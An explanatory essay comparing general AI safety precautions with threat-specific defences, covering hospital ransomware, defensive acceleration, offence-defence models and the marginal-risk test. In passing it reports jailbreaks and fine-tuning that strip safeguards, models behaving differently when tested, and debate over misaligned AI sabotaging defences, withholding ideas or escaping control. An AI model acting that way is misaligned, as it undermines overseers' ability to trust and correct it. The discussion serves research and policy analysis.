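# Using AI to defend against specific threats, and how this differs from general AI safety

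## Threat models, defensive uses and general AI safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people do harm, and there are two approaches to preventing this. In general AI safety, developers or governments apply precautions to AI systems themselves, whatever the threat. These precautions include limits on what a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can do, pauses in development, and alignment training, which teaches a model to use its abilities in line with human intentions. A threat-specific defence starts from one described attack, and its makers judge it by whether it reduces that threat. Defenders often use AI for this work, to search software for flaws, guard against biological weapons and answer disinformation.

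US authorities now give advice on defending against specific AI-enabled threats. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several sectors of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau urged organisations to look for suspicious network activity, fix security flaws and keep out unauthorised users. These measures make an organisation harder to attack but don't make the attackers' AI any less capable.

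### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what means, against what target and by what steps. The practice comes from computer security and national security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines threat modeling in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a particular thing, from a piece of data to a whole computing environment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends fuller scenarios that include the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and an estimate of its impact. It also recommends writing down assumptions, such as how much skill the attack would take, and revising the model as attackers change their behaviour. For most purposes, it is enough to specify the actor, means, target, steps and harm.

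A criminal group that locks a hospital's records for ransom is a simple example. Such an attack hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center on 19 February 2026. A group named Medusa claimed to be the actor in March, nearly a month later, according to News From The States. The means was ransomware, malicious software that locks or encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them without paying. The target was the medical center's systems, and the attack reached its phones, IT network and electronic patient records platform, according to Michigan Public's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026).

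The steps are the least certain part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attack as a chain in which the attackers gather information, choose a target, exploit a flaw in its software and then carry out their aim. Medusa's attack ended with a demand for money and a threat to publish stolen data. *Cybercriminals say they hacked UMMC, demand ransom* (Comparitech, 2026) reports that the group demanded $800,000 within a week. How the group got in is less clear. While the investigation was still open, a spokesperson for the centre ruled out a single user's error and a click on a malicious email.

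The harm fell on patients. Associated Press' *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the centre closed all its clinics in the state and cancelled elective procedures, though hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open. Staff wrote charts by hand. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the clinics reopened on 2 March, once staff could access patient records again. Some of the disruption came from the centre's own decision to take network systems down as a precaution, so a threat model that covered only what the attackers broke would understate the damage.

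Some of the five parts often stay blank. In November 2026 a cyberattack encrypted the databases of the University Hospital of Guadeloupe. The hospital suspended radiotherapy and staff went back to pen and paper, but it was unclear who was responsible, and no ransom demand had arrived. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reports that investigators were examining whether the intruders had come in through an IT supplier that hackers had reportedly compromised several months earlier. If so, a hospital threat model that covered only direct break-ins would have missed the route the attackers used.

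Criminals can carry out all these steps without AI, but AI changes how many skilled people the group needs and how long it takes to find a flaw. Bengio and colleagues describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which lower the skill an attacker needs. They also cite a developer's November 2025 report of an attacker who automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. By December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner. The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking for the bottleneck, the step where attackers would otherwise get stuck and where help from a model would matter most. For a group like Medusa, that might be finding the flaw.

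### Flaws, patches and who can use them

Suppose the hospital's records software has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. A well-meaning researcher who finds it will usually tell the software's maintainers privately and publish the details only after a set period, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This gives the maintainers time to write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects only users who have installed it, and a hospital that puts off the update may be worse off than before, because attackers can learn from the published details where to look. Bengio and colleagues report that groups linked to nation-states have used AI to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities.

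Finding vulnerabilities is the standard example of a dual-use capability, one that serves both attack and defence. Google's AI agent Big Sleep (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. In 2025 it reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in live systems. An attacker with an equally good agent could have looked for the same flaws.

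Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how it changes the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, both sides save money, and the balance shifts towards whichever side saves more. Defenders also have to spend money on writing patches and getting them installed, while an attacker may need only one flaw that somebody missed. Bengio and colleagues add that no standard method exists for assuring the quality of AI security tools. This makes the tools difficult to adopt in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, while criminals face no such constraint.

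Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model themselves. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards with further training or run it where no company sees what they ask. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds, an ability that one company restricts today will be present in a downloadable model within about a year.

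### Two answers to the same worry

A health ministry that expects groups like Medusa to use AI against more hospitals could turn to the companies that build the models. These developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with an attack, and can add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Filters reduce misuse, but determined users keep getting past the safeguards. One project that Bengio and colleagues cite gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts against leading models. Dual use is another difficulty, because a request to search records software for flaws can read the same whether it comes from Medusa or from the company that makes the software. A model that refuses both doesn't help the company find and fix the flaw.

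The developer might instead limit the model's abilities, either by leaving hazardous material out of the training data or by training the ability away afterwards. Leaving material out seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it can also remove useful abilities. That is a problem here because skill at finding flaws is close to ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

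Delaying the model's release, or releasing it to a small group first, avoids that problem. But once the delay ends, the hospital is safer only if somebody has used the time to repair its software.

The hospital and its suppliers would carry out a threat-specific defence. The suppliers can use AI to find flaws in their code, then fix them and send out patches, which the hospital has to install. The hospital can use AI to watch its network for unusual activity, and can divide the network so that staff can cut off an infected part while the rest keeps running. It can also keep backups offline, where an intruder can't reach them, and use them to restore its records without paying a ransom.

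These measures address different steps of the attack, so if one fails, the others may still limit the damage. The Mississippi centre said in a statement to reporters that its monitoring and recovery had worked as designed, and that it had returned largely to normal much faster than the national average. Its clinics were still closed for a week and a half. Medusa also threatened to publish stolen data, which backups cannot prevent, so a hospital that had planned only for lost records would have been unprepared for that threat.

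### Four differences

The hospital example brings out four points on which the approaches part.

| | General precaution | Threat-specific defence |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Anyone whom users of the model might harm | The hospital, and others that run the same software |
| Who must act | Developers of capable models | Software makers, hospitals and their suppliers |
| How people measure success | Refusal rates, tests for dangerous abilities | Flaws fixed, intrusions stopped, days until the records return |
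| If nobody foresaw the threat | It may still hold | It may miss the threat altogether |

Each row needs some qualification. A safeguard built into one model protects every possible victim, but only from attackers who use that model. Patched records software also resists attackers who use a different model or none.

Few companies train the most capable models, so a government can more easily reach all of them. But their precautions become much less effective once someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. There are far more hospitals, and many will patch their software late, but a hospital that does act is safer whatever the others do. Bengio and colleagues also point out that because the benefits of protecting society in this way spread widely, each organisation tends to invest too little.

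The results of both general AI safety work and defensive uses of AI are hard to measure. A safety developer can count how often a model refuses harmful requests in a laboratory, but that is only a distant measure of harm in a hospital, and models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them. For defensive uses, the number of days a hospital goes without patient records measures the harm much more directly. Even so, it is difficult to credit a good result to any one defence, because nobody sees the attacks that a patch prevented, and a rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better detection.

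General precautions ought to do best against unforeseen threats. A model that has learned not to help with harm should also refuse to help with an attack that no one anticipated. This advantage is probably smaller in practice because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Some threat-specific defences also work beyond the scenario that prompted them. An offline backup is as useful after a break-in through a supplier as after one through the hospital's own software. But a threat model built around criminals omits harms that involve no criminal, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, and alignment research is largely about those harms.

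Most organisations that work on these risks combine the two approaches. AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some have also announced AI agents that find and fix vulnerabilities, or have restricted sensitive products to vetted organisations. Bengio and colleagues call the wider principle defence-in-depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still hold. They compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. People who favour defensive acceleration, the view that protective technology should come first, disagree with advocates of a pause mainly about which layer to prioritise now.

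The two approaches also overlap in places. Developers use threat models in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes how these threat models can guide which vulnerability questions a model should refuse and which outputs need closer monitoring. Such a refusal restricts the model, as a general precaution does, but it addresses a specific threat. It can also interfere with another layer of defense, because a rule strict enough to stop Medusa may also stop the engineer who is repairing the hospital's software. The Forum therefore asks developers to weigh what both defenders and attackers gain from a model.

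## Defensive acceleration: building protective technology first

Advocates of defensive acceleration want people to build protective technology faster than the dangerous technology it guards against. This means putting money and talent into vaccines, air filters and secure software early enough that they are in place when AI makes attacks easier. The strategy covers whole fields of technology, so it is broader than a hospital's plan against one kind of criminal group.

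### Changing the order of inventions

The idea's earliest name, differential technological development, comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on threats to human survival. Bostrom thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence which technologies came first. He argued that they should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had such weapons.

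Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors restated the principle for governments and research funders. They want to speed up three kinds of technology. A safety technology makes the risky technology less harmful, as when a developer trains a model to refuse to help a group like Medusa. A defensive technology protects the target, as offline backups protect a hospital. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as when solar power replaces coal. So the principle covers general precautions as well as threat-specific defences.

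Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took up the defensive part and renamed it d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in nearly every field. Buterin accepts much of the accelerationists' case. He credits technology with the rise in life expectancy over the past century and thinks that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he doesn't expect the profit motive to pick the right technologies, and he notes that the ozone layer is recovering because countries signed an agreement to protect it.

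The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Bostrom's original idea was to slow some technologies as well as speed up others, but Buterin's first essay was almost entirely about speeding up. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he admitted that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing anything down.

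### What Buterin wants to build

Buterin divides defence into physical and digital, and each of those into two kinds. In large-scale physical defence, he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he wants tools that let people live without long supply chains. His example is Starlink's satellite internet, which helped keep Ukraine connected during its war with Russia.

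Small-scale physical defence is protection against biological threats. Buterin wants cleaner indoor air, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect it, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and vaccines that local manufacturers could make within a month of an outbreak. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for several such projects and requires them to be open source.

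Buterin divides digital defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can agree that Medusa attacked a hospital, so protection against it is cyber defence. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, so he calls protection against it info defence. Scams fall between the two. His favourite example of info defence is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches notes to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

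### Why he wants no one in charge

Buterin wants defences that work without a strong central authority, and he argues for them partly from history. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, and its regions hold much of the power, while people on the open Eurasian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He expects that freer governments would do better in other places too if technology could make those places as easy to defend as a mountain country. A few chosen examples can't establish this, and defensive advantages don't always last. The notes to a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, mention the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasion until siege weapons improved.

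His other reasons are more practical. A secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and vaccines that arrive quickly reduce the need to punish people for spreading a disease. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of danger, and cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

Buterin also polled his social media followers in 2023. In all nine polls, a majority preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly by one company, government or international body. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control already. He also doubts that open-source software spreads power very far, since only a tiny fraction of people can modify the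 programs they use.

### What happens when both sides invest more

AI could give attackers or defenders an advantage even if it helps both equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that equal growth on both sides can help one more than the other, and that which side it helps more can change as that growth continues.

Earlier writers often described the balance as a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the balance is 3 to 1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop that assumption. They write F(A, D) for the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They then choose a level of success, find the smallest A that achieves it, and divide D by that A. A higher result means an easier attack. Growth in investment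 favours offence if the result rises as D grows, and defence if it falls. Alternatively, they hold the ratio of the two investments fixed and examine how the attacker's success changes as both grow.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that extra effort mostly helps the attacker find gaps when investment is low, but that few gaps remain when investment is high, because the defender begins to cover everything. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and in their simple models it applies to both ground invasions and attacks on undiscovered software flaws. For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. They suggest that France's Maginot Line failed partly because it left such a gap. It didn't extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan exploited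 this.

Suppose a hospital's records software has 100 flaws. An attacker finds each flaw with probability p, and a defender independently finds and fixes each one with the same probability. A flaw is open to attack if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't fixed it, so the expected number of open flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws still open to attack |
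|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |

As the tools improve, the hospital's position gets worse and then recovers, but attackers can still use any of the nine open flaws. If a single flaw is enough for a successful attack, both sides would have to find about 99% of the flaws before the expected number left open fell to one.

The example assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, that all flaws are equally harmful and equally easy to find, and that the two searches are independent. Real software changes all the time, and even a repair can introduce new flaws (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). The independence assumption may be too pessimistic. If attackers and defenders used similar AI models, they would probably find many of the same flaws, and a defender who fixed them promptly would leave fewer for attackers to exploit.

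The most important assumption is that defenders promptly fix the flaws they find. Suppose both sides still find 90% of the flaws, but the defender fixes only a tenth of those it finds. Out of 100 flaws, the defender fixes 9, and the attacker finds about 82 of the remaining 91. The defender has made about as many repairs as when each side found only 10% of the flaws, but the attacker has found nine times as many flaws. Software makers ran into this repair bottleneck in 2026 during Project Glasswing, which gave them early access to a restricted Anthropic model.

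Many organisations are also slow to install the patches they receive. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy to apply security updates within two weeks. Firms that patch slowly have often escaped attack because there are more weak targets than skilled criminals. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each extra attack cheaper. If so, these firms could suffer through the phase in which AI favours attackers without ever reaching the one in which it favours defenders.

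*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding flaws and responding to attacks as separate investments. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best in the model by spending all the extra money on faster response. Compared with spending only on finding flaws, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30, in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10.

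*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps attackers and defenders. Once the race is under way, the attacker's AI also makes the defender's AI less effective. The formula then includes a term for this loss, which grows with the amount of defensive AI already in use. Defenders who rely heavily on AI detection therefore have more to lose as attackers improve. The 100-flaws example leaves out this effect.

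None of these models can settle which side AI favours today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that the question isn't very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence wherever it starts. For software, that means spending more on fixing flaws and installing the fixes, as well as on finding the flaws.

### Threats that may favour the attacker

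Defensive acceleration may not work as well in biology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about it because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example in which giving defenders a better model would not be enough. Even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study which suggests that offence has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

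Buterin answers that defenders don't need a cure for every pathogen if they can stop pathogens from spreading. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these could cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each carrier would otherwise infect 18 people, they would then infect only one, and the outbreak would stop growing.

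These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. The second assumption is the weaker of the two. In the 2024 interview, Buterin complained that experts agree that air filtering is valuable but nobody is seriously trying to install it everywhere. He thought the neglected measures would need at most $5 billion of government money. The spread of disease is also only one kind of biological threat, and Buterin says his argument doesn't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.

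Nielsen has a broader worry about "recipes for ruin", hypothetical technologies that anyone could easily make and that could destroy civilisation. If such recipes exist, a defence that works almost every time is not good enough, and Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them. He considers d/acc sensible if there are none, and only "a good start" if there are.

Buterin doesn't offer a way to prevent knowledge from being discovered. He rejects the usual alternative, surveillance of everyone by one dominant power. He argues that rival countries would not accept it and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. These objections are a reason to prefer defence where it can work, but they don't address Nielsen's point about threats that no defence would stop.

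### Sorting and paying for defensive technology

People also disagree about what counts as defensive. Nielsen observes that many nuclear-armed countries have described their weapons as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify but thinks the distinction is still useful. Air filters and early warning of disease, for example, have no obvious use in an attack. He is more cautious about military technology, because an engineer who joins the field to help in one war can't know which war their work will be used in next.

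AI is one of the hard cases. Bengio and colleagues warn that work on defensive AI may speed up attacks too, so funders have to judge whether the net effect is good. The effect of a bug-finding tool depends largely on who can use it. Buterin expects that a powerful one would do a lot of damage if only attackers had it, but he thinks developers would remove the flaws first if they could all run it before releasing software. That argument works better for new programs than for old ones already running in hospitals.

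Even plainly defensive technology needs funding, and Nielsen points out that markets often undersupply safety. He says the makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. He asked how Buterin would change the market and found no answer in the first essay.

Buterin gave a partial answer in *d/acc: one year later*. One of his proposals would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacked it and used it to cause catastrophic harm. A company with badly secured servers would then have a financial reason to protect them. He also proposed new ways to fund open-source projects. In one, called deep funding, jurors compare projects two at a time and AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of other comparisons. Liability would affect organisations that would never apply for a grant, but it would do little for a small hospital that can't afford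 better security.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Buterin's four fields deal mainly with people who misuse technology and with natural disasters. In 2023 he called superintelligent AI, or AI far more capable than humans, "the big elephant in the room" that his defences did not address. He doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. His preferred solution was for people to merge with AI gradually, though he admitted that the later stages "get weird". People would start with tools that keep a human involved and move on to brain-computer interfaces.

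The reply he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who argued that defences take decades to build, while AI as capable as humans might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. In response, he proposed a way to pause. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed a permit every week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

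Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. The pause is meant to give people time to install defences. Others have a similar aim in discussing the "adaptation buffer", the time society has to prepare before a frontier ability becomes widely available.

Barnett and Scher also want governments to have an "Off Switch", the ability to stop AI development by controlling specialised chips. But they want the halt to last until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed safely, which might take decades. They consider loss of control the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. Defensive acceleration would not solve that problem, because filters and patches don't change the AI's goals. Buterin fears that an organisation strong enough to enforce a long ban would use its power for other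 purposes. His permit scheme is meant to limit this risk by making the pause all-or-nothing, so that nobody can exempt a favoured user.

The most detailed argument over superintelligence concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario's leading AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings. He also suggested that individuals could run an AI on their own devices to warn them about manipulation. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI already in a strong position, he argued, if they created a good chance that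 its attack would partly fail.

He set three conditions for this. Some local authorities must stay independent of the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in this ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI would not be on humanity's side. He granted that a rival with a well-aligned AI could foil any particular attack. But he expected companies that took the time to align their systems to fall more than three months behind, and feared that a six-month gap would be too large to overcome. In the same discussion, Abram Demski added that the leading AIs would be designing the defences and could design them badly.

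Tom Davidson thought a six-month lead might matter less than Kokotajlo feared, because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask its AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 most promising defences. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, this would be some evidence of misalignment.

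Kokotajlo doubted that staff would agree on what such an omission meant. He compared them to the public, which has not forced OpenAI to adopt the corporate reforms that outside experts might recommend. Lukas Finnveden answered that a whole company pressing its AI for defences would have far more leverage than a few campaigners pressing OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI.

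Much of this dispute depends on whether people will have a capable AI they can trust when they need to build the defences. If they do, Buterin's plan has a chance even against a stronger opponent. If every leading system is misaligned, investing more in defensive technology may only give those systems more defences to sabotage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the defences would arrive in time even in easier cases. He asked why, before chatbots began encouraging people's delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

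The two sides are closer on timing. Kokotajlo agreed that slower progress would leave more time to develop and deploy defences. Buterin still supports alignment research and wants to slow down superintelligence, which he thinks would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three.

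## Resilience: placing defences where the harm occurs

Buterin is mainly concerned with when people build defences, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are more concerned with where to put them. They think the main defences against misuse belong at the point where an attacker tries to do harm, such as a hospital's email system, rather than inside the AI model that helped the attacker. They make what is probably the strongest published case for putting threat-specific defences ahead of general precautions.

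### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email that reminds hospital staff of a deadline and tells them to open an attached form. The email is harmless in itself, and a hospital manager might ask for the same one. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To be sure it never helped the criminal, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails for anyone.

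This differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. Developers may eventually stop jailbreaks, but a model that writes the hospital email hasn't broken any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty with disinformation. A propagandist could get accurate summaries of real news stories from a model that refused to write anything false, then add misleading context. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

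One possible solution is to give the model more context. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model could judge a user's intentions better if it had access to their personal information. But an intruder could then steal that information through the model, and security engineers try to give every program only the access it needs.

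They would rather strengthen defences that already work against human attackers. For phishing, these include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. An email filter can stop a harmful message whether a person or a model wrote it. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening purchases of dangerous materials.

Engineers in older fields already work in a similar way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call safety work "downstream" when it assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", which means it deals with a model's ability to evade human control or produce harmful content, whatever the setting.

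Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. At first they also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but they corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that tradeoff is worthwhile.

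That correction weakens the argument a little. A developer doesn't need the context if it is willing to refuse a whole class of requests, including harmless ones. Refusing to write any emails or answer any questions about bioengineering would block far too many legitimate uses, but there may be narrower topics in biology that few honest users need help with. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) argues more generally that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

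A company that runs a closed model can also look for misuse after the fact. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging a single request, because an investigator may have hundreds of an account's queries to read, and sometimes an actual attack to compare them with. A developer loses this option when people run its open-weight model on their own computers.

### The marginal-risk test

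If no model is safe in every setting, a government deciding whether to restrict a new one needs to know how much danger it adds, not just that criminals could misuse it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk and proposes a six-step test for it. The test is based on threat modelling in computer security and designed for open-weight models. The paper tries it on two kinds of misuse.

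| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and the people behind it | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Establish the risk without open models | Attackers have long had free tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one bot made over 100,000 images of women |
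| 3. List existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, pay for reports of flaws and protect systems in layers | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and several real cases have caused harm |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against the added risk | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone, so nobody can withdraw them, but platforms can act against distribution |
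| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Offenders may move to encrypted or anonymous platforms |
| Result in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Without the second step, analysts can easily blame a model for a danger that already existed. An open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but so could the internet. If analysts compare the open model with a closed one, Kapoor and colleagues want them to check how well the closed model's safeguards work rather than assume that it is safer.

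They also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The six weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the risk. These gaps also help explain why researchers disagreed so sharply, since they had often examined different parts of the problem.

The result for software flaws is out of date. It was based on the assumption that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI might upset that balance.

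The comparison between AI models and the internet has also weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that information was never the hard part, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Their argument is still a good reason to control materials, but a model that can guide a novice through laboratory work provides more help than a search engine.

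Analysts therefore have to repeat the test as models improve, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose each of ten new models raises the chance of a successful attack by 5% compared with the models already available. Each release looks acceptable, but after the tenth the chance is 63% higher than at the start. Analysts could avoid this by comparing every new model with the models that were available on one fixed date.

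Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and leaves out threats nobody has thought of.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. General precautions act on the first two stages. The paper concentrates on the other three and sorts measures for them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

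Avoidance makes an attack harder or less attractive to attempt. A hospital worried about phishing could stop publishing its staff's contact details, and the police could make punishment more likely. Defence applies if criminals send phishing emails anyway. The hospital could flag suspicious messages and let only a few employees open its most sensitive records. Remedy applies if the criminals get into the hospital's systems. Backup systems and rehearsed repair plans would limit the harm to patients, and a compensation scheme would spread the cost.

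The same approach applies to different threats. If AI-made fakes distorted an election, the remedy in an extreme case might be to rerun it, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Bernardi and colleagues also consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies leave more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until systems have proved trustworthy, requiring human approval for some decisions, and letting government agencies remove a harmful AI from its role. They offer these as examples, without claiming how well they would work. Removal would be of little use against an AI that could resist it.

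Adaptation also takes time. People have to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check the results, then begin again as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting in this way. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation is necessary because controls on models become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As the cost falls, more developers can build such a model, and some will release it without safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues want to combine controls with adaptation, as countries do with climate change when they cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still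 occurs.

### Nonproliferation and adaptation buffers

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments can restrict chip exports, require licences to build or distribute advanced models, or ban open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this as a main strategy. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and as training costs fall, governments would have to monitor more and more organisations.

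They also think nonproliferation would leave society with a few weak points. If thousands of organisations relied on the same model, attackers could use one flaw against all of them, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single leaked model could also defeat the restrictions, and it would do more damage if governments had neglected other defences.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models fairly easily, because few developers can afford the huge computing clusters these models need. But to stop terrorists from using AI to hack a power grid, governments would have to control every model capable of doing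 it. The cost of building such a model falls quickly, and Toner thinks that what once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later.

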